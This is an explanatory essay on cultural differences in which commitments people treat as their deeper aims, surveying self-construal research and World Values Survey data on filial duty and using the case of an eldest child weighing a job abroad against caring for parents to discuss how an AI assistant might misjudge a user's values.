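# Cultural variation in which commitments count as a person's deeper aims

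## What does it mean to appeal to a person's deeper aims?

A deeper aim is a commitment that a person uses to judge their more immediate goals and would give up last. Advisers appeal to such aims when they tell someone that a plan conflicts with something the person cares about more. The argument works only if the person does care about it. Cultures differ in which commitments people usually hold as deeper aims. Common examples are duty to parents, the family's standing and self-fulfilment. Psychologists and sociologists have tried to measure how widespread each is in different countries. AI assistants have made these differences a practical concern, because a handful of systems now advise people all over the world, often with very little information about the person asking.

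An eldest child asks an AI assistant whether to accept a job abroad that would change the course of their career. Their ageing parents need regular support, which the younger siblings cannot provide alone. Relatives and the wider community insist that the eldest has a duty to stay. The parents say they will manage, but the eldest can see them struggling. Jeripity Venkata (2026) put almost exactly this dilemma to three AI systems in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*

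People do bring such questions to chatbots. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, including whether to take a job or move halfway across the world. Careers accounted for 26% of the requests and relationships for 12%. A classifier assigned each conversation to its most prominent topic, so the eldest child's question could have been counted under either careers or relationships.

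### Two replies to the eldest child

An assistant could advise the eldest to go, which we can call the growth reply. The assistant could argue that they have worked for a chance like this, that it may not come again, and that turning it down out of guilt would mean giving up on becoming the person they want to be. It could add that siblings, paid carers and regular flights home can cover much of the support.

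The care reply is just as kind but supports the opposite choice. According to this reply, the eldest noticed that their parents were struggling, even though they denied it, because the eldest cares a great deal about them, and would find little satisfaction in a career built while they went without help.

Both replies appeal to the user's own values, so both depend on a claim about the user that could be false. The growth reply holds only if the user puts becoming a certain kind of professional ahead of most other things, and the care reply holds only if success abroad would seem hollow to them once their parents had suffered for it. The message doesn't settle whether either claim is true. The user writes that the job would transform their future, but not that they long for that future, and they mention duty only as something other people say they have. The remark about the parents struggling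 is the best evidence available, but a person could write it out of love, guilt, or fear of the neighbours' opinion.

The job is an immediate goal. The user might want it in order to master a profession, escape from a small town, or pay for a parent's operation. If an equally good job came up twenty minutes from the parents' house, a user who wanted mastery would be delighted, but one who wanted to escape would still want to leave.

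This way of talking rests on an idea from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that people have a reason to act only if it is connected with something they care about or could come to care about by reasoning soundly from where they now stand. Williams used the term "ground project" for something close to a deeper aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes ground projects as deep commitments that constrain and direct a person's practical reasoning. These commitments need not be moral. In one of Williams's examples, a fictionalised Gauguin rejects his obligations to his family because painting matters more to him, and the eldest child could also have a project that matters more to them than their family obligations.

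An attributed aim is a deeper aim that an adviser assumes a person has, whether or not the person has it. In the growth reply, the aim attributed to the eldest child is professional growth, and in the care reply it is devotion to the parents. People often attribute aims in ordinary conversation. Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981) gives the example of a patient who persistently denies any interest in staying healthy. Others still say the patient has a reason to take the medicine, because they think that at some level the patient must want to be well. That assumption is usually right about health, but it is much less reliable when an adviser thinks the eldest child must, at some level, want to grow or want to stay.

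An old friend of the eldest child would draw on years of acquaintance, but an assistant that has only one message and does not ask for more relies on a default guess, meaning the aim it attributes to a user who has not said what matters most. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says the model should attend to a user's "final goals" as well as the immediate request. It gives the example of a programmer who asks for help with one bug and probably wants the whole program to work. That guess is safe because almost nobody wants broken code, but any guess about the eldest child is much less safe. The document also says the model should avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It lists honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's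 growth as marks of real care, and an assistant could use that list to justify either reply to the eldest.

### Internal and external critique

Internal critique criticises a person's goal by appealing to other aims the person holds, while external critique appeals to values the person does not hold. The distinction comes from the philosophy of social criticism, where *Reason, Recognition, and Internal Critique* (Kauppinen, 2002) classifies ways of criticising a society by whose standards the critic uses. If a critic condemns a foreign custom merely because people at home disapprove of it, the people who practise it can ask why that disapproval should matter to them.

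The eldest child can give the same answer. If the eldest has always sincerely put family first, an adviser who points out that the move would leave nobody to drive the parents to hospital is offering internal critique. But if the eldest broke with the parents years ago and helps only because an aunt telephones to complain, an adviser who argues that children should look after their parents is offering external critique. The growth reply can be external too. Telling a devoted child that they owe it to themselves to put their own development first appeals to someone else's value.

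Kauppinen gives two reasons why advisers prefer internal critique, which uses the standards of the person being advised. First, outside standards may reflect the history and prejudices of the critic's group, a problem internal critique avoids. Second, internal critique is more likely to work, because a person who holds a standard already has some motivation to live up to it.

Williams illustrated the point about motivation with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family presses him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life and family pride doesn't motivate him. Williams allowed that Owen might come to believe that the tradition of military honour does give him a reason, and from then on the family would be appealing to something he cares about. Williams also counted personal loyalties among the motivations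 that can give a person reasons. Internal critique therefore doesn't inherently favour self-interest, and for many people the most internal appeal an adviser could make is to their concern for their mother.

An external critique can appeal to universal standards as well as local custom. "Everyone should live their own life" and "every child owes their parents care in old age" are both offered as true for everybody, whatever the listener thinks. Kauppinen sees two difficulties with universal standards: no proposed foundation for them has won general acceptance, and norms abstract enough to cover everyone tend to be remote from what moves people in a particular situation. Kauppinen treats neither difficulty as conclusive. External critique is sometimes appropriate. If the eldest planned to leave two frail people with no food and no money, a decent adviser would object whatever the eldest valued.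 The adviser should then say openly that the objection is moral, without appealing to the eldest's "true self".

Internal critique is easier when the critic holds people to standards they have openly declared. For example, an eldest child may have said that family comes first, yet plan to leave before arranging any help. Critique is harder when people have never put their standards into words, because the critic has to reconstruct them from feelings, informal sanctions or proverbs. Kauppinen's example is a Taliban recruit who is convinced that his religion requires him to beat a woman, but feels a vague guilt afterwards, which is a sign of a norm he has not acknowledged.

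Most advice to the eldest child has to take the harder form, since the user has declared so little. Guilt in the message is ambiguous evidence that the user's real commitment is to the parents, because people can also feel guilty about breaking rules they think are bad. Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, calls the prospects for criticising a whole social order without outside standards bleak, but an adviser talking to one person has an advantage because that person can reply.

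### Three errors about what someone values

An adviser who attributes an aim to a person can be wrong because the person lacks it, ranks it lower than the adviser supposes, or means something else by it.

An appeal to a deeper aim fails most simply when the person doesn't have that aim. Suppose an eldest child applied for a job only because a recruiter called, and mostly wants a quiet life near old friends. A reply that appeals to growth then appeals to nothing this person wants. A reply that appeals to care fails just as completely with an estranged child who visits only to keep an aunt quiet. In Williams's terms, a claim that someone has a reason to act is false if nothing in their motivations supports it. A user in this position will often notice the mistake and can point it out.

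Mistakes about ranking are harder to catch because the user agrees with the premise. They do want to grow, and the offer excites them, but they would give it up before they let their parents go without help. Williams pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something and stronger reasons against it, so an adviser can be right that the eldest has a reason to go but wrong to treat it as decisive. When two aims conflict and no arrangement satisfies both, Williams thought that a person has to consider which carries more weight, and that they can do this without measuring both in a common unit. The ranking may also shift with the details, so the same eldest might stay if their father needs help with washing and leave if he needs help with his tax return.

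An adviser and a user can also use the same word to mean different things. When the eldest says that they want a fulfilling life, the assistant takes this to mean a career that stretches them. But the eldest would find fulfilment in meeting a duty, by being the child who was there at the end of a parent's life. "Care" varies in the same way, since one person cares for their parents by paying for a good nurse and another by having dinner with them every evening. Williams noted that part of deliberation is settling what would satisfy an aim one already has, as when somebody who wants an entertaining evening works out what would make it entertaining. An adviser who does this for the user can repeat the user's own words and still recommend something they do not want, while both may believe that they are discussing the user's values.

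The three errors call for different evidence. A survey question about whether family is important can show roughly how many people lack the aim. To learn how people rank it, researchers have to ask them to choose between family and something else. Neither question shows what respondents understood by "family", so researchers also need interviews or questions about particular situations.

### Individualism, collectivism and culture

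A society is called individualist if it gives priority to personal goals and collectivist if it gives priority to the goals of the family or group. Researchers often treat individualism and collectivism as the two ends of one scale. Jeripity Venkata, following the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, used a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

The labels describe societies, and the people within each society vary. Many children in individualist societies move home to nurse a parent, and people in collectivist societies often defy their families. Psychologists use a separate term, self-construal, for how an individual defines the self in relation to other people. A single score for a country can also obscure what matters to the eldest child, since a society might expect people to choose their own spouse and still expect them to house their parents.

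Culture here means shared patterns of expectation and habit that make some aims more common in one population than in another. Knowing someone's culture can therefore help an assistant guess their aims, but it does not settle what they value. Suppose 70 of every 100 eldest children in country A would put caring for their parents before a career, compared with 40 of every 100 in country B. An assistant that had to guess an eldest child's priority should guess care in A and career in B, but it would still be wrong about 30 of every 100 in A and 40 of every 100 in B.

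Suppose a user in country A mentions that they have already started looking at flats abroad, and that people who put career first are four times as likely to write this as people who put care first. The odds that this user puts care first drop from 70:30 to 70:120, a probability of about 37%, so this user is now more likely to put career first, even though most people in the country put care first.

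An assistant may not even know the user's country, only the language of the message. Jeripity Venkata cautions that language is not the same as cultural identity, and that the audit measured how models respond to such signals, not what users from each country want. An eldest child who writes in Hindi may have grown up in Leeds, and two siblings from the same house in Lucknow may disagree about whether the eldest should go.

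## Do people in different cultures understand the self differently?

Researchers have found that people in different cultures describe themselves differently, but the differences don't run neatly from West to East, and some contradict the best-known earlier theory, from Markus and Kitayama (1991). The two psychologists argued in *Culture and the Self* that Western cultures encourage an independent self-construal, in which people think of themselves mainly as individuals, and most other cultures an interdependent one, in which people think of themselves mainly as sons, daughters and colleagues. They argued that this affects how people think, what they feel and what they strive for. An adviser would have reason to expect different deeper aims from people who thought of themselves in these different ways.

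### Independent and interdependent selves

A person with an independent self-construal sees the self as a bounded whole made up of traits, abilities, preferences and goals that stay much the same in any company. Other people matter mainly as a standard of comparison and an audience that can confirm who that person is. Someone with an interdependent self-construal sees their relationships and roles as the most important facts about themselves. They also have opinions and talents, but see these as changing with the situation and think a mature person can hold them back when a relationship requires it.

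Markus and Kitayama considered the independent view typical of much of the United States and Western Europe. They attributed the interdependent view to Japan and other Asian cultures, as well as African, Latin American and many southern European ones. These were claims about general tendencies. They suggested that their description of the typical American self might fit White middle-class men best, and acknowledged that some views of the self might fit neither description.

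The theory predicts that people with independent selves will try to be unique, express themselves and promote their own goals, while people with interdependent selves will try to belong, occupy their proper place and promote other people's goals. Someone might promote another person's goal because they have adopted it so completely that they experience it as their own, or they might keep their own goals separate and help with the other person's while trusting that person to look after theirs. The eldest child with the job offer, for example, might want the parents to be comfortable in the way that other people want a promotion. Alternatively, the child might be keeping up one side of a long exchange, and might feel released from it if the parents had never kept up theirs.

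Ambition can come from either kind of self. Markus and Kitayama drew on the psychologist Yang, who distinguished striving to meet one's own standards from striving to meet the expectations of others, usually the family. Two students may work equally hard to get into a leading university, one to develop a talent and the other to raise the family's standing. In 1974, Yu found that people with a stronger drive to achieve also tended to score higher on familism and filial piety. There were also anecdotal reports that Japanese students lost interest in achievement after getting into the college of their choice, which makes sense if they had been working to meet their families' hopes. An assistant that takes the eldest child's excitement about the job as a wish for personal growth may be mistaken about whose hopes the job would fulfil.

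### Measuring a self-construal

The Twenty Statements Test measures self-construal by having participants answer the question "Who am I?" repeatedly. Researchers then count how many answers name a psychological trait, such as being curious, rather than something else, such as a role. Matsumoto's *Culture and self* describes a 1989 study in which Cousins compared American and Japanese participants on this test. Americans gave a larger share of psychological traits, as the theory predicts. But when Cousins asked people to describe themselves at home, at school or with friends, the Japanese gave the larger share. Markus and Kitayama concluded that Japanese participants would readily describe themselves in terms of traits once they knew which situation they were describing. An assistant that asks a user "what matters most to you?" without specifying a situation might similarly miss answers the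 user would give if it named one.

Questionnaires are quicker, and the most influential is the one Singelis published in 1994. Participants rate how far they agree with statements about independence, similar to "Being able to take care of myself is a primary concern for me", and about interdependence, similar to "I will sacrifice my self-interest for the benefit of my group". The questionnaire has a separate scale for each, so the same person can score high on both.

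Questionnaires of this sort can detect differences among people in one country, but they have worked much less well for comparing countries. In a 1990 study, Kitayama and Markus asked Japanese respondents whether they held on to their own views and whether they never forgot a favour. The more independent respondents reported feeling pride and anger more often, while the more interdependent ones reported more frequent feelings of shame, indebtedness and closeness to others.

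### The trouble with Japan

The theory's clearest contrast was supposed to be between Japan and the United States. In his 1999 critique, Matsumoto first objected to the logic of the evidence. According to the theory, culture shapes people's self-construals, which then shape their thoughts, feelings and motives. The studies that Markus and Kitayama cited compared countries on some outcome, such as how similar to others people felt, and attributed the difference to self-construal without measuring it. Another difference between the countries could have produced the same result.

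Matsumoto then reviewed the 18 studies he knew of that had tested whether Americans were more individualist and Japanese more collectivist. Seventeen of them gave the idea little or no support. The exception was Hofstede's well-known survey, which used data from the 1960s on businessmen at one multinational company. In one of the 17, Japanese students gave less collectivist answers than American students to nearly every question about sharing with or helping people close to them, including the questions about parents.

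Results with Singelis's scales were no better. In Hawaii, Asian Americans did score higher on interdependence and lower on independence than White Americans. But in comparisons between the United States and Japan, one team found Americans more interdependent, and another found the Japanese more independent. Two other teams found Americans more independent, as expected, but found no difference in interdependence.

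Matsumoto thought that Japan might have changed as it grew richer. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues had found that Japanese working adults over 40 were more collectivist than both Japanese and American students. A single survey cannot separate the effects of age and generation, but the result shows that it is misleading to treat students as representative of a whole country. An assistant that assumes Japanese people are collectivist could misjudge a 25-year-old in Osaka even if the assumption fits her father.

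Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, came to similar conclusions. *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy* (Vignoles, Owe and colleagues, 2016) cites Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002) and Levine and colleagues' *Self-construal scales lack validity* (2003) for the finding that self-report scales had repeatedly failed to show the expected differences between East and West. Levine's team and another team had also tested whether answers to Singelis's questions formed two scales. The results ranged from 0.25 to 0.65 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

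These failures count against the scales as well as the theory, because a poor questionnaire can miss a real difference in self-construal. People may judge themselves against their neighbours, so a considerate person among very considerate people may report being only moderately considerate. People in some countries also agree more readily with any statement, and most self-construal scales had few or no reverse-worded items to correct for this. Still, as Vignoles and colleagues complained, researchers who blame their samples or scales whenever a prediction fails make the theory impossible to refute.

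### Kitayama's reply

Kitayama's answer was that researchers should test for independence and interdependence in people's habits of attention and feeling, rather than in their beliefs about themselves. In 2009, *A Cultural Task Analysis of Implicit Independence*, by Kitayama, Park and colleagues, described both as "mandates", general ideals that a culture encourages people to live up to. Each person pursues the mandate through a few tasks of their own choosing. One American tries to be unique, another promotes herself, and a third works to keep his self-esteem high. Years of practice turn these tasks into habits, which may not match what people believe about themselves.

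Kitayama and colleagues gave five such tests to 94 students in the United States, 125 in Germany, 95 in the United Kingdom and 122 in Japan:

- Students read short stories, such as one about a surgeon who covers up a serious mistake, and rated how far character and circumstances explained the behaviour.
- They looked at a line inside a square and redrew it in a new square, keeping either its exact length or its proportion to the square. The first version rewards attention to the line alone and the second rewards attention to the surroundings.
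- They recalled ten everyday situations, such as being stuck in traffic, and reported how strongly they had felt emotions such as pride and anger, compared with friendly feelings and shame.
- From the same reports, the researchers calculated whether each student's happiness rose more with pride or with closeness to others.
- Students drew their social network with circles for themselves and their friends, and the researchers measured how large they had drawn themselves.

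Japanese students scored as less independent than all three Western groups across the five tests. American students were more independent than British and German students on every test except the first, where the Western groups did not differ. The researchers attributed the Americans' greater independence to the history of voluntary settlement on the frontier. A questionnaire that asked the same students directly about their independence and interdependence gave anomalous results, as earlier questionnaires had.

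There is good evidence of a difference between Japanese and Western students, but most of it has little to do with deeper aims. An adviser cannot infer from how a person attends to a line in a square whether they would turn down a job for their mother's sake. The test of happiness comes closest because it concerns what people find rewarding, but nobody in it had to choose between achievement and closeness.

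The tests also reveal little about individuals. Vignoles and colleagues point out that students' results on the five tests were unrelated to one another, so a student who drew herself as a big circle was no more likely than anyone else to be happiest when she felt proud. Kitayama and colleagues had expected this, because people pursue the same ideal through different tasks. So a confident, self-promoting message gives an assistant poor evidence that the user puts achievement first.

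### Seven dimensions

Vignoles and colleagues thought the questionnaires had failed because they combined too many things in two scales. Someone can rely entirely on themselves and still feel a sister's sadness as their own. To find out which kinds of independence go together, the team collected 62 statements, taking many from earlier scales and writing opposites for others. They gave these to students, mostly at secondary school, in 16 nations across Europe, Africa, the Middle East, South America and Southeast Asia, and 2,924 students completed both rounds. After correcting for respondents' general tendency to agree, the researchers found seven separate dimensions, each with an independent and an interdependent end.

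A second study tested the dimensions on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, this time including North America and East Asia. The researchers made the statements more concrete, often by replacing "my group" with "your family", and asked people how well each one described them. They also encouraged people to compare the statements with each other rather than themselves with their neighbours. The results supported the seven dimensions, both for individuals and for whole cultural groups.

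The table below lists each dimension and the world regions that score highest and lowest on it. Zero is the average of the six regions, and positive scores lean towards independence. The unit is one standard deviation between cultural groups, so a large score means that a region's groups differ greatly from other groups. The scores don't measure how much people within a group differ.

| Area of life | Independent end | Interdependent end | Most independent region | Most interdependent region |
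|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the self | Difference | Similarity | Latin America (1.04) | Sub-Saharan Africa (−1.21) |
| Experiencing the self | Self-containment | Connection to others | Sub-Saharan Africa (1.22) | Middle East (−2.37) |
| Making decisions | Self-direction | Receptiveness to influence | West (0.77) | Eastern Europe (−0.64) |
| Looking after oneself | Self-reliance | Dependence on others | Middle East (1.29) | Sub-Saharan Africa (−1.43) |
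| Moving between contexts | Consistency | Variability | Latin America (0.85) | Southern and Eastern Asia (−0.79) |
| Communicating | Self-expression | Harmony | Latin America (1.07) | Southern and Eastern Asia (−0.82) |
| Conflicting interests | Self-interest | Commitment to others | Sub-Saharan Africa (1.64) | West (−1.01) |

The West is the most independent region on only one of the seven dimensions, and on another it is the most interdependent. Almost half of the correlations between dimensions were negative. If cultures varied along a single scale from interdependent to independent, groups that scored high on one dimension would also score high on the rest. Groups that valued being different also valued self-expression (a correlation of 0.88), but groups whose members kept their happiness separate from that of their families tended to rely on others for help (a correlation of −0.89 between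 self-containment and self-reliance).

The samples were not representative of their countries. Researchers recruited people through friends, students' families, trade unions and shopping centres, and each group had between 69 and 318 members. The team discarded nine further groups after finding duplicated answers. The statements came from earlier research on independence and interdependence, so the study left out other ways views of the self might differ, such as attitudes to hierarchy.

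### Latin American, Middle Eastern, African and Japanese selves

Latin Americans were at least as independent as Westerners on six of the seven dimensions, though Markus and Kitayama had counted them among the interdependent. They emphasized being different from others, saying what they think and behaving consistently around different people. Vignoles and colleagues suggest that the region's history of settlement may explain this, much as Kitayama argued for the United States. These findings don't rule out familism, since a person can value being different and still put family first. Self-direction was the exception, though results varied widely within the region. Urban Peruvians ranked fifth of the 55 groups on making their own decisions and rural Peruvians ranked last, although each sample had only about 80 people.

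Middle Eastern groups, from Egypt, Lebanon, Oman and Turkey, combined the strongest connection to others with the strongest self-reliance. People in these groups said they felt a relative's sadness as their own but preferred not to depend on anyone. The researchers connect this with accounts of "honour cultures", which value both toughness and close attention to other people. In a family like this, ageing parents might well insist that they can manage while their child suffers from seeing them struggle. If the assistant took the parents at their word, it would consider their self-reliance but overlook the child's sense of connection.

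The African groups, from Cameroon, Ethiopia, Ghana, Namibia and Uganda, stressed similarity to others and dependence on them, as researchers had expected from earlier writing. Unexpectedly, they also scored high on self-interest and self-containment. The Baganda of Uganda were the most self-contained of all 55 groups, while highland Ethiopians leaned slightly towards connection with others.

Japan, the original model of interdependence, was unusual even within Asia. Its two samples ranked first and third of the 55 groups on self-direction, meaning they were among the least inclined to ask their families for advice before making a decision. Malaysians ranked second to last. Japanese respondents did fit the theory in other ways. They said they relied on others for help and behaved differently with different people. An assistant that assumed all East Asian users want their parents' guidance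 would be making a poor guess about Japanese users.

Vignoles and colleagues found that region explained less of the variation between cultural groups in how people make decisions than in any other aspect of the self they measured. It accounted for only 23% of the variation in self-direction, compared with 93% for connection to others. They also warn against turning their six regions into new stereotypes.

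### Personal achievement and good relations

Of the seven dimensions, self-interest versus commitment to others is the closest to the eldest child's problem. The final questionnaire measures it with three statements: that personal achievements matter more than good relations with people close to you, that the reverse is true, and that your own success matters even if it disrupts your friendships.

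Vignoles and colleagues found that groups in more individualist societies leaned towards commitment to others rather than self-interest (individualism and self-interest had a correlation of −0.43). This contradicts the usual view that people in individualist societies should be the most self-interested. Groups in more developed countries also leaned towards commitment to others. Africa was the most self-interested region, followed by Latin America. Of all 55 groups, city dwellers in Italy were the most committed to others, and the Owambo of Namibia were the most self-interested.

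The researchers interpret African self-interest as an adaptation to hard living conditions, and they reject the romantic idea that poor communities make up for hardship with greater solidarity. The answers could also mean that, where pensions are rare and one salary supports a dozen relatives, a person puts achievement above getting on well with people because the family needs the money. Yang's distinction between two kinds of ambition allows for this, but responses to the three statements don't show which kind a person has. If an assistant took a high score in Accra as permission to recommend the job abroad "for yourself", its recommendation could be right even though its reasoning was mistaken.

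The first version of the questionnaire came much closer to the dilemma. It included one statement about always putting your family first, even if that means sacrificing your own goals, and another about following your own goals even when they are very different from your family's. The researchers dropped both, along with ten others, because each of the twelve either measured its dimension too weakly or overlapped with another dimension. That was a reasonable way to build a clean scale, but the remaining statements are about getting on well with people, which is different from caring for parents. An eldest child may quarrel every day with the parents they are nursing, or stay on excellent terms with them by sending money and phoning every Sunday.

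Groups within the same region also differ widely in how far they favour commitment to others over self-interest. Egyptians were among the groups most committed to others, while people in mostly Christian East Beirut leaned towards self-interest. Participants in Sichuan leaned clearly towards commitment, and those in Beijing were near the middle.

### Which self is the real one?

Markus and Kitayama quote Kiefer, an observer of Japan, who thought that many Japanese people regarded their roles as the centre of the self. They noticed when their feelings clashed with what a role demanded, but they gave the role priority because feelings were changeable and hard to control. Japanese parents also praised children for being *sunao*, or open-heartedly cooperative, and a child who cooperated in this way was expressing the self, not giving it up. Advisers who tell people to be true to themselves assume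 instead that a person's private wishes are more truly theirs than their roles. The growth reply to the eldest child uses this language when it talks about becoming the person they want to be. But to someone raised to value *sunao*, being true to yourself could mean staying with the parents.

Iwao tested a related difference in a 1988 study. Participants read about a father whose daughter brings home a partner of another race. In one version of his response, the father privately thinks he will never allow the marriage but tells the couple he is in favour of it. This was judged the best response by 44% of the Japanese participants but only 2% of the Americans, and 48% of the Americans judged it the worst. Most Americans presumably thought the father had been untrue to his real views, while many Japanese participants seem to have thought he was right to keep his private feelings to himself.

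This evidence is old, and it comes almost entirely from Japan, which is an extreme case. Of the 55 groups in the 2016 survey, the two Japanese groups were the most likely to say that they change depending on whom they are with. Chileans and Turks were among the most likely to say that they stay the same, so an appeal to a constant inner self might make good sense to them. But a constant self can have many different aims, including being a devoted daughter.

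Self-construal is most useful to an assistant for suggesting other ways to interpret a user's choices. An ambitious user may be working for the family, and a user who stays at home may be doing what they most want. Self-construal is much less useful for predicting which aim a user would give up last, because two people can both define themselves through their families and still disagree about whether a good daughter stays or goes abroad and sends money.

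How people understand the self can also affect how they say what they want. Markus and Kitayama imagine a host offering lunch to a friend. An American host lists the sandwich fillings and asks the friend to choose. A Japanese guest might find the question bewildering, because they would expect a good host to have remembered what they like and already made the sandwich. Parents who say they will manage may similarly hope that their child will understand what they want without being told. An eldest child who tells an assistant about these parents, but doesn't mention wanting to stay, may expect the assistant to understand that too.

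## What do people in different countries name as their main aims in life?

Most people in most countries count family among their main aims. Countries differ much more in how firmly people say so and whether they think adult children have a duty to look after their parents. Surveys that ask about aims directly are more relevant to the eldest child's dilemma than measures of self-construal.

### Making parents proud

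The World Values Survey (2024), which researchers have repeated with national samples since 1981, includes the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud". Respondents can agree strongly, agree, disagree or disagree strongly. Most rows in the table below come from the survey's seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. The rows for India, Germany and China come from the sixth wave, and their percentages leave out people who gave no usable answer.

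| Country and year | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree or disagree strongly | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2018 | 1,008 (84.0%) | 185 (15.4%) | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.5%) |
| Nigeria, 2018 | 967 (78.2%) | 248 (20.0%) | 20 (1.6%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Indonesia, 2018 | 2,245 (70.2%) | 918 (28.7%) | 31 (1.0%) | 6 (0.2%) |
| India, 2012 | 2,479 (64.5%) | 1,216 (31.6%) | 150 (3.9%) | 233 (left out) |
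| Germany, 2013 | 594 (31.2%) | 821 (43.2%) | 487 (25.6%) | 144 (left out) |
| United States, 2017 | 770 (29.7%) | 1,296 (49.9%) | 520 (20.0%) | 10 (0.4%) |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 330 (27.0%) | 708 (57.9%) | 182 (14.9%) | 3 (0.2%) |
| Australia, 2018 | 419 (23.1%) | 929 (51.2%) | 444 (24.5%) | 21 (1.2%) |
| China, 2012–13 | 272 (13.6%) | 999 (49.8%) | 734 (36.6%) | 295 (left out) |
| Macau, 2019 | 114 (11.1%) | 539 (52.7%) | 368 (36.0%) | 2 (0.2%) |
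| Japan, 2019 | 72 (5.3%) | 708 (52.3%) | 290 (21.4%) | 283 (20.9%) |

These are unweighted counts of interviews, so they are not estimates for whole populations. Survey researchers normally weight such counts so that overrepresented groups count for less. Weighting could not close the gap between Egypt and Japan, but it could easily reverse a small one. The United States and Taiwan differ by 2.7 percentage points in strong agreement, and even simple random samples of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The Indian row is also out of date. The European Values Study, a sister project, reports that the survey's final update in April 2024 added Indian interviews from 2023.

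In countries that researchers usually call individualist, a high share of people agreed that making their parents proud was one of their main goals in life. About 80% of Americans agreed, as did 79% of people in the UK, which ranked 12th of 24 countries in UK Values' *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness*. In China, about 63% agreed. An assistant that considered this goal only for its Asian users would overlook it in most Americans.

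Agreement with the statement doesn't favour either reply to the eldest child. Some parents would proudly tell the whole street about a daughter's job in Toronto, while others would be ashamed that she left. A user in Cairo who wants above all to make her parents proud still has to work out how hers would feel about her leaving.

### Response styles

People in different countries also use answer scales differently, and these habits, called response styles in psychology, can look like differences in values. In Japan, a fifth of the sample said they did not know whether making their parents proud had been a main goal. In the full samples, 57.6% agreed in Japan and 79.6% in the United States, a gap of 22 points. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures were 72.9% and 79.9%, a gap of seven points. Some people who said "don't know" may have been politely declining to answer, and others may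 never have thought of their lives as having main goals.

Japanese respondents seem to have been lukewarm about the goal concerning parents in particular, or at least about announcing it to an interviewer, rather than reluctant to give strong answers of any kind. Chen, Lee and Stevenson did find in 1995 that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the middle of rating scales more often than North American students, and that Americans were the most likely to choose the ends. But a general reluctance should also have affected the people who disagreed with the statement about parents, and 12% of them in Japan disagreed strongly, close to the 14% in the United States. Among those who agreed, 9% in Japan and 37% in the United States did so strongly.

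The figures from Egypt, Nigeria and Indonesia raise the opposite doubt, that people may agree with any statement out of habit. When at least 98% of a sample agrees, the answers hardly distinguish one person from another. Questions that force people to choose avoid this problem. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares answers from 24 countries to a question that asked people to pick, from a list of 11 qualities, up to five that are especially important for children to learn at home. Among Nigerians, 58% chose obedience, as did 56% of Egyptians, compared with 21% of Americans and 3% of Japanese. Countries therefore differ in what people want from children even when a habit of agreeing cannot affect the result.

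### A duty to care for parents

Another statement in the World Values Survey is "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". This time respondents can choose a neutral answer. The figures in the table below come from the seventh wave and are again unweighted.

| Country and year | Agree strongly | Agree | Neither | Disagree or disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
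| Egypt, 2018 | 81.5% | 16.3% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| China, 2018 | 62.0% | 36.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Bolivia, 2017 | 28.7% | 60.7% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 21.3% | 53.3% | 12.8% | 12.5% |
| Greece, 2017 | 17.3% | 42.6% | 23.4% | 16.2% |
| Germany, 2017–18 | 10.5% | 37.2% | 15.1% | 36.2% |
| South Korea, 2017–18 | 9.5% | 48.8% | 31.9% | 9.8% |
| Australia, 2018 | 6.3% | 26.1% | 32.9% | 33.5% |

*Family policy from a global perspective* (2025), a comparison of family attitudes and policies, covers more countries and scores each country's average answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more disagreement. People in all the African countries and a large share of the Asian ones strongly agreed that children have this duty. Only Australia and New Zealand scored above 0.5, and only slightly, but disagreement was also relatively high in Japan, Germany and the United States. Among the 24 countries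 that UK Values compared, agreement was lowest in the UK (31%), Sweden (30%) and Japan (26%).

People's main aims vary almost as much among Western countries as between those countries and the rest of the world. The Institute for Family Studies, an American organisation that promotes marriage and family life, reports that 79% of Portuguese, 76% of Italian and 73% of French adults accept a responsibility to care for ageing parents, compared with 47% in Germany and 21% in Finland. An adviser guessing at a "Western" user's aims would guess quite differently if they pictured someone from Portugal rather than Finland.

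The share of people who aim to make their parents proud can also differ widely from the share who accept a duty to care for them. About three quarters of Australians said that making their parents proud had been a main goal, but only a third accepted a duty to provide long-term care. In the UK, the figures were 79% and 31%. In China, more people accepted the duty of care (98% in 2018) than named their parents' pride as a main goal (63% in 2012–13). The Chinese figures are several years apart, although Kseniya Kizilova of the World Values Survey Association told the Institute for Family Studies that values of this kind don't change quickly. A dislike of strong language is also unlikely to explain the weaker Chinese answers about pride, since 62% of Chinese respondents strongly agreed about care.

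An Australian eldest child may long for their parents' approval and still think the state should pay for a carer, while a Chinese eldest child who never cared much about making their parents proud may still find it unthinkable to leave them without help.

The statement about care is also about adult children in general, so it measures a norm rather than a person's own aims, which an adviser needs to know. People can accept the norm without feeling that it matters much to them, and a daughter who rejects it may nurse her father for ten years because she loves him.

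### Japan and the Confucian heritage

Of all the countries in the first table, Japan had the smallest share of people who strongly agreed that making their parents proud had been a main goal. It also had the least agreement of 24 countries that adult children owe their parents long-term care. Confucian traditions teach filial piety (the norm that children owe their parents respect, care and sometimes obedience), but these surveys give an assistant little support for inferring from Japan's Confucian heritage that a Japanese user will put their parents first.

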